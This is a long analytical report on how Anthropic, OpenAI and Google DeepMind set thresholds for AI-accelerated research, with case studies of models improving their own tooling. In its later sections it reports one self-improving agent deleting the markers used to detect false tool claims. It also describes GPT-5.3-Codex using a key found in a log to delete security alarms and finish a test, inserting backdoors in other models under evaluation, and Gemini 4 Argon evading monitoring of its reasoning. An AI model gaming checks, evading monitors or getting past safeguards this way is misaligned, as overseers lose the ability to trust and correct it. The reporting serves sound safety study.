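1. Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions, and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

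The second condition replaced the 2018–2024 average with a comparison to a world in which AI does not help with AI research. Because nobody can observe that world, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its people would have advanced with the same chips but without Claude, which already writes most of the company's code. On its website, Anthropic described the revision as a minor clarification, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes".

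### Version 3.4 and the case of a steady pace

Version 3.1 could count the threshold as crossed if AI doubled the rate of progress relative to a world without it, even if other sources of progress ran out and the overall pace stayed flat or fell. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July and apparently the latest version, excludes that case by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period that Anthropic has seen without significant AI contributions. "Extended" means at least three model generations. The continuing trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

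The wordings give different answers in these four invented cases.

| Case | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model does all the work of a junior researcher, but progress does not speed up | Crosses AI R&D-4 | No | No | No |
| Researchers become twice as productive and progress speeds up by a third | No | Depends on the reading | No | No |
| AI doubles progress relative to a world without it, but a chip shortage holds the overall pace at its old level | No | Probably not | Probably yes | No |
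| The pace doubles solely because companies buy more chips | Unclear | No | No | No |

Anthropic made the July change because it thinks the threshold should mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace gives no particular reason to expect explosive progress. That reasoning is fair about speed. But in the chip-shortage case, AI systems would be responsible for about half of the company's progress, and people might understand much less of the research than before. If the danger is that people lose track of how new models are developed, it remains even when progress looks normal from outside. Anthropic would have to catch it through the separate row on misaligned systems. In the changelog, Anthropic admits that the R&D threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

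### Verdicts since April 2026

Anthropic has found every model since Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, relying less and less on formal tests. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under version 3, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card. The model scored at or near the maximum on many of the concrete evaluations, so they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities, and the conclusion that risks remained low involved judgement calls.

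Anthropic could often assess later models by comparing them with its other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In June Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was weaker than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation and did not cross the threshold. In July it found that the research abilities of Claude Opus 5 were comparable to those of Mythos 5. It wrote that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers" and had not caused a dramatic acceleration.

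Comparing models is reasonable here, because a model weaker than one already in daily use is unlikely to double the rate of progress. But it makes every assessment depend on the assessment of the strongest model. If Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5, it also misjudged Opus 5, and the saturated tests would not reveal the mistake.

The company's second Risk Report, from August 2026, covers February to July. In it, according to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic rated the overall risk from automated R&D as low and judged that its models did not meet the threshold. The company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to saturate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, also notes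 "noticeably less conviction" behind the rating.

Anthropic's judgement that progress is "not yet twice as fast" is probably right for now, because the condition is a doubling of progress as a whole and most of the evidence for acceleration concerns the output of individual engineers. But the phrase could mean 1.2 times or 1.9 times, and the difference affects how much warning remains. Anthropic is also the company with the most to lose from a different answer, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that at several points it concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Still, Anthropic announced that its confidence had fallen, which a company intent on reassurance would be unlikely to do.

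### What happens after a crossing

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also doubts that one company could meet the highest security requirements alone. The think tank RAND describes its own strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

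The old promise was never absolute. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 moves that exception to the centre of the policy. For a model that crosses the R&D threshold, which Anthropic calls "highly capable", it now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

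- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and it must delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

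Neither situation covers the race Anthropic worries about most, a close one in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic has not promised to pause in such a race, though it remains free to, as version 3.1 makes explicit. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds by their multiples alone is therefore misleading. Anthropic's doubling comes sooner than OpenAI's fivefold acceleration, but OpenAI's policy at Critical is to halt further development, while Anthropic could continue development after crossing its own threshold.

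If Anthropic crossed the threshold and withheld so much of a Risk Report that outsiders could not judge its conclusions, it would also have to give at least one independent reviewer an almost complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Its wider plan for this level includes ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and what it calls "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all critical AI development that other AI systems search for signs of trouble. Parts of the plan are already under way, including the security projects, which Anthropic had launched by April 2026.

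Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that states cannot steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse them, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals. It should also allow for the possibility that its AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic hopes to meet these standards but does not commit to doing so alone.

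The policy is stricter about internal models. Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated R&D than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

### A rate is visible only after it has changed

A threshold based on pace can be confirmed only after progress has already accelerated. If Anthropic waited for a full year of doubled progress before acting, it would have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate, one year more than usual. OpenAI's lagging indicator, if measured over three months, would also allow an extra year's worth. Releases come months apart and differ in size, so the first one or two unusually large steps could look like luck.

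METR also thought that Anthropic's argument in the February report neglected the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automated, and it asked the company to publish evidence that would serve as more of a leading indicator. The second condition in version 3.1 covers acceleration without full automation, but it is a threshold and does not provide the earlier evidence METR requested.

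Anthropic can act before the measurement is complete, because the condition covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. How much this helps depends on the quality of the forecast, and the tests that a good forecast needs have saturated, so they no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The alternative condition, full substitution for the research staff, could in principle be met before a new model had any effect on the pace. But it applies to the entire staff, so a model that could take over nine in ten research jobs would not meet it, even though it might already have changed the pace a great deal.

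Anthropic accepts these drawbacks because it wants the threshold to detect AI research so fast that it could bring on every other danger in the policy, including new weapons, before anyone had prepared. The speed of progress is closer to that harm than any test score. Productivity is easier to survey, but it can rise severalfold without much effect on that speed. Models also cannot saturate a pace, as they can a fixed set of tasks. For early warning, though, Anthropic needs harder tasks and better records of how its staff use the models, and METR's recommendations for the survey (a larger sample, more neutral framing and finer answer options) would take very little effort.

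## Google DeepMind: separate levels for acceleration and automation

Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models, has one threshold for a model that speeds up AI research and another for a model that can replace a research team. Both are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company published version 3.1, apparently the latest, on 17 April 2026, and its *Frontier safety* page lists three earlier versions, going back to May 2024. It calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Unlike OpenAI's Critical, the term does not mark the upper of two tiers. Reaching a level does not automatically halt development.

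### The two definitions

A model reaches the acceleration level if it has been used to speed up AI development and, as a result, AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it "can fully automate the work of any team" of Google researchers who try to make AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost.

The acceleration level requires that a model "has been used" already, so a newly trained model cannot be at that level, however capable it is. The automation level depends on what a model "can" do, which Google DeepMind could in principle test before anyone relied on the model.

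The acceleration level has no number, whereas OpenAI requires progress to be five times as fast and Anthropic twice as fast. Google DeepMind does not specify how much acceleration is "substantial", which years the "historical rates" come from, or whether "AI progress" means its own or the whole field's. The last distinction matters because the company could use its models to catch up with rivals, which would accelerate its own progress without moving the frontier any faster. The wording leaves room for judgement, but it would also make it very hard for an outsider to show that Google DeepMind had crossed the level.

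The automation level is more concrete, though "any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Under the first reading, a model could qualify by replacing a small group that tunes code for Google's chips. The second reading fits better with the framework's reason for strict security at this level, which is that someone with enough computing power could use the model to reach far greater capabilities in a short time. The cost condition excludes a model that could replace ten researchers but costs as much as a hundred. As computing gets cheaper, such a model could later reach the level without becoming more capable.

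### Why Google DeepMind tracks both

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) links the two levels to four dangers. Progress could become too fast for institutions to keep up with, and research could come to rely on untrustworthy systems that might subvert it. Malicious actors could develop dangerous AI more easily, and large differences in automation could destabilise relations between countries or concentrate economic power. The company concluded that acceleration and automation would probably appear together, but that either one alone could increase some of these risks. It did not try to calculate the expected harm because there is no historical data.

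Models could write most of a laboratory's code and help its researchers run twice as many experiments, while people still chose the experiments and studied the results. Progress might then become too fast for governments to keep up with, even though no model could replace a team of researchers. A model could also replace a team while a chip shortage kept progress at its old pace, and a threshold based only on pace would miss this.

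If "any team" means at least one team, Google DeepMind's automation level might cover a model that could replace a single team, whereas Anthropic's condition applies to its entire research staff. Separate levels also let Google DeepMind match its security to what a thief would gain by stealing a model.

### Security and deployment

For security, Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against more capable attackers. It recommends security level 3 for the acceleration level and security level 4 for the automation level. For dangerous abilities in biology, cybersecurity and manipulation, it recommends "2+", an enhanced form of security level 2. The recommendations for AI research have been unusually strict since version 2, as Google DeepMind (2025) pointed out when it announced that version.

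Level 3 may include measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own, and level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger protection for data centres. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows. A thief who took only the weights would lack the rest of the system, so Google DeepMind does not think the most expensive security is justified for such models. A model that could replace a whole team would be worth far more on its own.

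These security levels are recommendations, however. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If every leading company protected its models badly, Google DeepMind could do the same and still comply with its framework. OpenAI's clause about rivals is stricter because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than they are. Google DeepMind argues that level 4 would be effective only if the whole field adopted it. That is reasonable, since a thief needs to steal from only one company, but it is a poor reason for Google DeepMind to weaken its own security.

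The deployment rules are better suited to the danger. Before Google DeepMind deploys a model that has reached either level, it must develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, and the responsible internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable. The rules cover public release and "high-risk internal deployments", and the framework gives automating AI research as an example of the latter. Google DeepMind may continue to develop a model before its deployment safeguards are ready, but it may not use the model to automate research without this approval. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement requires only security controls.

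A model reaches the acceleration level only through internal use, but the review should come before risky internal use. Google DeepMind therefore has to anticipate the acceleration to complete the safety case in time. The framework also requires a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but staff may have been using the model for months by then.

Version 3.1 adds a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. One such level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company must then periodically assess the risk, including from internal use. Version 3.0 had a similar level and a harder one, for a model that might undermine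 control even while people monitored its outputs. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to the harder level.

### How alert thresholds give warning

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below a Critical Capability Level to warn that a model could reach the level before the next assessment. The threshold may combine test scores, expert opinion and other information. When a model sets off an alert, the company examines how close it is to the level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but if the model is still far from the level, Google DeepMind may raise the alert threshold instead.

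In cybersecurity, for example, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert, as did Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of 12 hard challenges. The company then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 attacks that were more realistic, and it completed none of them from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the level but kept its safeguards in place.

The gap between the alert and the level has to be at least as large as the progress models make between assessments. If scores usually rise by 10 points between assessments, an alert 10 points below the level is just far enough away. But if AI research speeds up and scores rise by 20 points, a model can pass both the alert and the level between two assessments. To account for this, the framework lets Google DeepMind test more often or move the alert. In AI research, however, the acceleration that makes the gap too small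 is also the danger the alert is meant to detect, so the company would have to widen the gap before it was sure that it needed to.

### Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench

Google DeepMind tested for both levels with RE-Bench (the Research Engineering Benchmark), which Wijk and colleagues introduced in 2024. It consists of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the model has to make a training script run faster, and in the Scaling Law Experiment it uses small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access.

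Gemini 3 Pro had 32 hours for each task, divided into 16 two-hour attempts. Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them and took the best score in each sample. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it used the average instead, because the model cannot see its score on that task and so cannot pick out its best attempt. It then expressed every score relative to a human expert's solution.

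Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three tasks. The gain on the Scaling Law Experiment is more interesting because the model had to judge its results without a score to guide it, as researchers often do. Google DeepMind reported that the combined score was still "substantially below the alert threshold", but gave no figure for either. It concluded that the model had reached neither level.

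The conclusion about automation is well supported, because a model that struggles with short, clearly defined tasks is unlikely to be able to replace a team. The conclusion about acceleration is weaker. Google DeepMind in effect had no separate test for acceleration and inferred the conclusion from the automation result, arguing that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of research, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up progress much. But RE-Bench tests a model working alone, and one that is mediocre alone can still make its users much faster. The company also expects acceleration to come from larger systems, such as its coding agent AlphaEvolve, but it tested Gemini 3 Pro in a general-purpose scaffold from METR.

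Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was more capable than earlier Gemini models of sabotaging research on its successors, but unreliable at complex sabotage with several steps.

### Beating the experts on average

A model could match or beat the human solutions on average and still be well below the automation level. Suppose a score of 1 equals the expert's solution, and a model scores 4 on one of five tasks and 0.5 on the others. Its average is 1.2, although it did only half as well as the expert on four tasks. This average would be misleading because a research team could not make up for four failed projects by making one script run extremely fast.

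Taking the best of 16 attempts also helps the model. If it has a 10% chance of finding an excellent solution on each attempt, it has about an 81% chance of finding at least one in 16. This is a real advantage when scoring the attempts automatically takes little compute. But when each attempt is a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, no team can spare the chips for 16 of them, so it needs to choose well the first time.

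Even a model that beat the expert on every task would show only that it can do several hours of work on a problem someone else chose. The automation level covers everything a team does, including deciding what to work on, dropping failing projects and working with other teams, at a cost close to the team's. Google DeepMind can therefore reasonably set its alert above the expert's score, but it should publish the score that triggers it, so that readers can tell how much warning remains.

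### Gemini 4 Argon

In its next major report, Google DeepMind considered its own experience of using its models for research as well as their test scores, which the framework already allowed. Google DeepMind does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its experience is good evidence of what its models can do for that research. This reasoning is weaker for biological risks, because a criminal group might work harder than the company to get dangerous advice out of a model.

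In its overall assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. The two findings are compatible. For example, if coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it four times as fast, the project still takes 70% of the original time, an overall speedup of only about 1.4 times.

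In the report's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out that, without safeguards, the model is approaching the levels for cyberattacks, biological information, and stealth and situational awareness. Neither AI research level is on the list. Together with the two findings, this suggests that Google DeepMind considers Argon below both. The stealth result still matters for research, because giving a model even part of the work on its successor is riskier if it can evade oversight. Mowshowitz also notes that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

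The internal assessment of the laboratory is closer to what the acceleration level describes than RE-Bench is, because it covers what has happened to research at Google, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz thinks that overall assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail completely in one that only wants to look safe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement. Reporting the RE-Bench results beside the internal findings would help, since outsiders can run the benchmark themselves.

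### The three companies' thresholds compared

Only OpenAI has a threshold for assistance. All three companies have one for the rate of progress and one for replacing researchers.

| Company | Assistance | Rate of progress | Replacement of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: an engineer-level assistant for every researcher | Critical: five times the 2024 pace | Critical: a superhuman research scientist |
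| Anthropic | None | Twice the pace without AI, and twice the fastest earlier pace | The entire research staff, at up to five times the cost |
| Google DeepMind | None | Acceleration level: "substantially" faster than before | Automation level: "any team" improving AI, at similar cost |

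## GPT-5.3-Codex and AlphaEvolve: models that improved their own tooling

A model can do a lot of work on its own development without reaching any of these thresholds. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, ruled out High capability in self-improvement, a level OpenAI compares to giving every researcher an engineering assistant. Both statements can be true because staff gave the model many separate jobs and stayed in charge of the project.

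### What GPT-5.3-Codex did

OpenAI's staff worked with early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex while training and preparing later ones. Researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor the training run and find bugs in it. Codex also tracked patterns throughout training, analysed the quality of the model's interactions, proposed fixes, and built applications that helped researchers see how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models.

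Engineers used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. When users ran into strange errors, team members used Codex to look for the causes. It found bugs in how the harness assembled the model's input text and helped explain why the system rarely reused results it had already computed. During the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex adjusted the number of GPUs (the chips that run the model) as traffic rose and fell.

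GPT-5.3-Codex also helped evaluate itself. One researcher wanted to know how much more work it completed per turn than before. The model devised simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, signs of progress, and positive and negative reactions from users. It ran the rules over all the session logs and reported that people were happier with the new agent and that it made more progress per turn. Some early test results were counterintuitive, so a data scientist also used the model to build new data pipelines.

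People started nearly all of this work. A researcher asked the productivity question, engineers noticed the errors, and someone still had to accept any proposed fix. Adjusting the GPUs seems to have needed the least human direction, but it keeps a finished model running and doesn't improve it.

OpenAI describes the overall effect as a "powerful acceleration" of its teams, but gives no estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model. It also uses the name Codex for an agent that can run on different models, so it isn't always clear whether GPT-5.3-Codex or a predecessor did a particular job. The benchmark results don't show how much the model helped either. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and its predecessor scored 56.4%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of a desktop computer, the score rose from 38.2% to 64.7%. Any part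 of that gain could have come from the model's own help, better training data or human ideas.

### Why OpenAI ruled out High

OpenAI based its decision on two evaluations. In Monorepo-Bench, the model receives a copy of OpenAI's internal code from before a change and has to make that change from a description. It succeeds if its version passes hidden tests. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as the two GPT-5.2 models.

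OpenAI-Proof Q&A is much harder. It consists of 20 real problems that each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day, and the model has to work out the cause from old code, logs and experimental data. GPT-5.3-Codex scored slightly lower than its predecessor. The GPT-5.5 system card, which OpenAI published in April 2026, lists GPT-5.3-Codex's score as 5.8%, or about one problem in 20, the highest of the three models compared.

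The model helped debug its own training run but could explain almost none of the company's worst bugs, which had each held up a whole team for a day. Both can be true because most bugs are less serious than that. In everyday use, staff could also choose which bugs to give the model, offer hints and discard wrong diagnoses, whereas the score counts only single, unaided attempts.

The tests support OpenAI's conclusion that the model wasn't equivalent to a good research engineer. But the High threshold concerns a model's effect on the company, and both tests measure a model working alone. In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that many of its researchers and engineers considered their job "fundamentally different" from what it had been two months earlier. This is weak evidence because it comes from a product launch, but it concerns the effect the threshold describes, so OpenAI should have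 weighed it alongside the test scores in the system card.

The card also reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to compromise other models by fine-tuning them, for example by inserting a backdoor. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and outperformed human machine-learning practitioners. Apollo found that the model rarely acted covertly of its own accord. The tasks were short, and Apollo did not test whether the model could hide sabotage from people watching for it. Even so, someone who lets this model work on a training run, including its own, can no longer assume it couldn't tamper with the result.

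### GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and the cost of running a model

OpenAI's later examples include numbers because they concern inference (running a trained model to produce answers), where it is easy to measure whether a change has helped.

OpenAI used to split the requests on a chip into a fixed number of chunks so that large and small requests could share it, but that number didn't suit every pattern of traffic. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), Codex analysed several weeks of real traffic and wrote rules for dividing the work more efficiently. After that, the system generated text more than 20% faster. Codex also helped engineers set up experiments and decide which ideas deserved more effort.

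Three months later OpenAI gave its model more freedom. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously rewrote the company's production kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's mathematics on the chips. These rewrites and the model's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving users by 20%. OpenAI's staff had already trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in two programming languages and had invested in tools for checking that the new kernels gave correct results.

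GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on its own draft model. Of OpenAI's examples, this is the closest to AI research. A large model normally produces one token at a time, which is slow. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them at once. If the guesses are good, the large model produces several tokens in one step. GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure. It then started the training run, monitored it, and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. Token generation efficiency rose by more than 15%.

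In this case an AI system designed experiments and trained a neural network, much as a research engineer would, but the network was a draft model that assists a larger one. A better draft model makes more guesses that the large model accepts, so answers arrive sooner, but the large model's weights and capabilities stay the same.

OpenAI placed both generations below High in self-improvement. For GPT-5.5, it added a test with 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. The model's median score was 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4's, and it became less reliable as the problems got longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold. The large savings in inference therefore did not require a model that could replace a research engineer.

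### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

OpenAI reports the results of its work on inference but says little about the method. Google DeepMind has been more open about AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that it announced in May 2025. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, the system improves a program by repeating a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. The evaluator is code that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
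2. AlphaEvolve takes a "parent" program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes a change, usually by naming a passage of code and writing its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the change and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, and promising programs become the parents of later ones.

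The white paper illustrates the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. Gemini suggests increasing the network from three blocks to six and using a different method to adjust its weights. The evaluator can then train the new network and measure its accuracy, so a person doesn't have to judge whether the idea sounds good.

AlphaEvolve keeps a varied collection of programs, including some that could lead to a better design later, because a search that always chose the highest-scoring parent could get stuck on small variations of one idea. In the original system, the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer, better ones. Users can also arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that a bad program fails an easy test before the system spends more computation on a harder one.

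The loop can find things that experts have missed. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, known since 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the search program it was improving to reach this result, so it wasn't a single lucky guess. The score is also very hard to dispute, because a method's correctness is unambiguous and anyone can count its multiplications.

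Gemini's weights do not change, even after thousands of attempts. AlphaEvolve accumulates programs in a database, and Gemini can build on its earlier successes only because AlphaEvolve puts them back into the prompt.

### What Google gained

Google used AlphaEvolve on several parts of its own infrastructure. The first three results below are from 2025, and the last two are from Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

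| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| How a kernel used to train Gemini divides up large matrix multiplications | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
| Low-level GPU code for attention, a central operation in language models | Up to 32.5% faster |
| How Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres | On average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
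| How the Spanner database reorganises its stored data | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Strategies for the compiler, which turns code into runnable programs | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |

In the top row, the 23% reported by Google DeepMind (2025) is the speedup of one kernel, while the 1% is the reduction in total training time. A kernel that runs 23% faster does the same work in about 19% less time. For that to shorten the whole of training by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%. Headlines about a 23% gain in AI training therefore greatly overstate the result, although a 1% saving is still worth having on a run that occupies thousands of chips.

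Google Cloud describes the data-centre saving, which also sounds small, as continuous. According to VentureBeat, the new rule targets machines that have run out of one resource, such as memory, while their processors sit partly idle. AlphaEvolve's solution was short, readable code, so engineers could check it before they relied on it. AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly without them.

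AlphaEvolve also saves engineers time. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel went from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. By May 2026 the company was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better cache management policies, a task that had previously taken people months. The time saved may well be worth more to AI research than the faster kernel, since those engineers can work on something else.

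AlphaEvolve and Gemini form a feedback loop. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it shortened Gemini's training, and Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better with stronger models. But the loop is recursive in the strict sense only if each new Gemini makes the next improvement faster or larger, and there is little public evidence of that. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. The 2026 update shows AlphaEvolve spreading to more problems, which is valuable, but it doesn't give a newer figure for Gemini's training time or show that the gains on any one problem are growing.

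### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it. Other researchers have used a similar search to improve the agent itself, letting it edit its own scaffold while the underlying model stays fixed. The best-known example is *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for ordinary software, so the Darwin version makes a change and tests whether it helped.

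The process starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The agent attempts a set of programming tasks. A language model analyzes the logs of the agent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the agent edits its own code to add it. If the modified agent still works, it joins an archive with its score. The next round starts from an agent in that archive, usually a good one but not necessarily the best.

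After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to write several solutions and choose among them. Many of these changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model, so they weren't specific to one model or one test.

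This is closer to recursive self-improvement than the OpenAI or Google examples, because editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so a better coding agent should be better at improving itself. The researchers tested this with a version in which a fixed agent made all the edits, and it did worse. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, also did worse.

Part of the rise from 20% to 50% probably reflects how simple the first agent was. A model that can only replace a whole file will make mistakes it would avoid with a proper editing tool, so adding the tool lets it use ability it already had. Once the scaffold no longer limits the model, further gains have to come from the model's own knowledge and reasoning, which the process can't change. The researchers also fixed the benchmark, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, so the agents had no control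 over them.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, described a commercial version of this idea when it released its M2.7 model in March 2026. An early version of M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving the scaffold of a programming agent. In each round it analysed failures, edited the scaffold, ran the tests, and decided whether to keep the change or undo it. The successful changes were fairly ordinary, such as a reminder to look for the same bug in other files after fixing it and a check for whether the agent was stuck in a loop. MiniMax reported a 30% improvement on its internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat. It also estimated that M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of the workflow of one of its research teams, with people making the critical decisions.

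### Who writes the score

In all these searches, the AI system could try out ideas easily because a computer could score them. Somebody had to decide what the score should reward, which can be the hardest part. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies AlphaEvolve's evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints in their problems and working out which goals and scores led to valid solutions.

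A flawed score can reward the wrong behavior. When Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used its tools, one version removed the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. GPT-5.3-Codex did something similar in a cybersecurity test described by OpenAI. The model had set off too many alarms to be allowed to finish, so it found a key in a log file, deleted the alarms and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the oversight, and the model kept trying the same approach without success. People can catch such tricks by reading the winning solution, which is one reason readable code is useful, but they will catch fewer if the system makes thousands of changes a week.

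Much of AI research also has no score that can be computed quickly. Testing whether a kernel is faster takes seconds, but testing whether a new architecture makes a better frontier model might require a company to train one. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing on each candidate, while a hypothetical three-month training run on a modest 5,000 chips would use nearly 11 million chip-hours. Researchers run small experiments instead, but then someone has to judge which results will hold at full scale. Anthropic's supervision project produced a small-scale result that didn't transfer cleanly.

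Gains on any single target also tend to level off. A kernel can't run faster than the chip allows, a scaffold can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and speeding up a job that takes 5% of the time can't save more than 5%. But overall improvement can continue as long as people keep finding new targets that a computer can score. Within a few months, OpenAI went from dividing up requests to rewriting kernels to redesigning a draft model, and each target offered new savings. How long this can last is unknown and depends partly on whether models learn to find the targets themselves.

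### Helping to build a model and improving it unaided

"Instrumental in creating itself" means that GPT-5.3-Codex contributed to its own development, not that it created itself alone. Its help with debugging may well have affected its final weights, since a bug in a training run can spoil the resulting model. But people designed the run, chose what the model should learn, and decided when it was good enough to release.

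GPT-5.6 Sol worked more independently on the draft model, choosing the experiments and managing the training run without waiting for instructions. OpenAI still picked the problem and the measure of success. The Darwin Gödel Machine and M2.7 had more autonomy in another respect, because they diagnosed their own weaknesses and kept or discarded changes without human approval. However, they could change only the scaffold.

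To improve itself unaided, a system would have to do all of this for the weights of its successor, and also invent a reliable test. The decision to keep a change is already automatic in scaffold experiments, where a bad edit costs a few dollars and one command undoes it. A company has far more reason to leave that decision to a person when the change is a training run that takes months of computing and produces a model that will write the company's code.

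## GPT-6 Astra: how a model is tested for self-improvement

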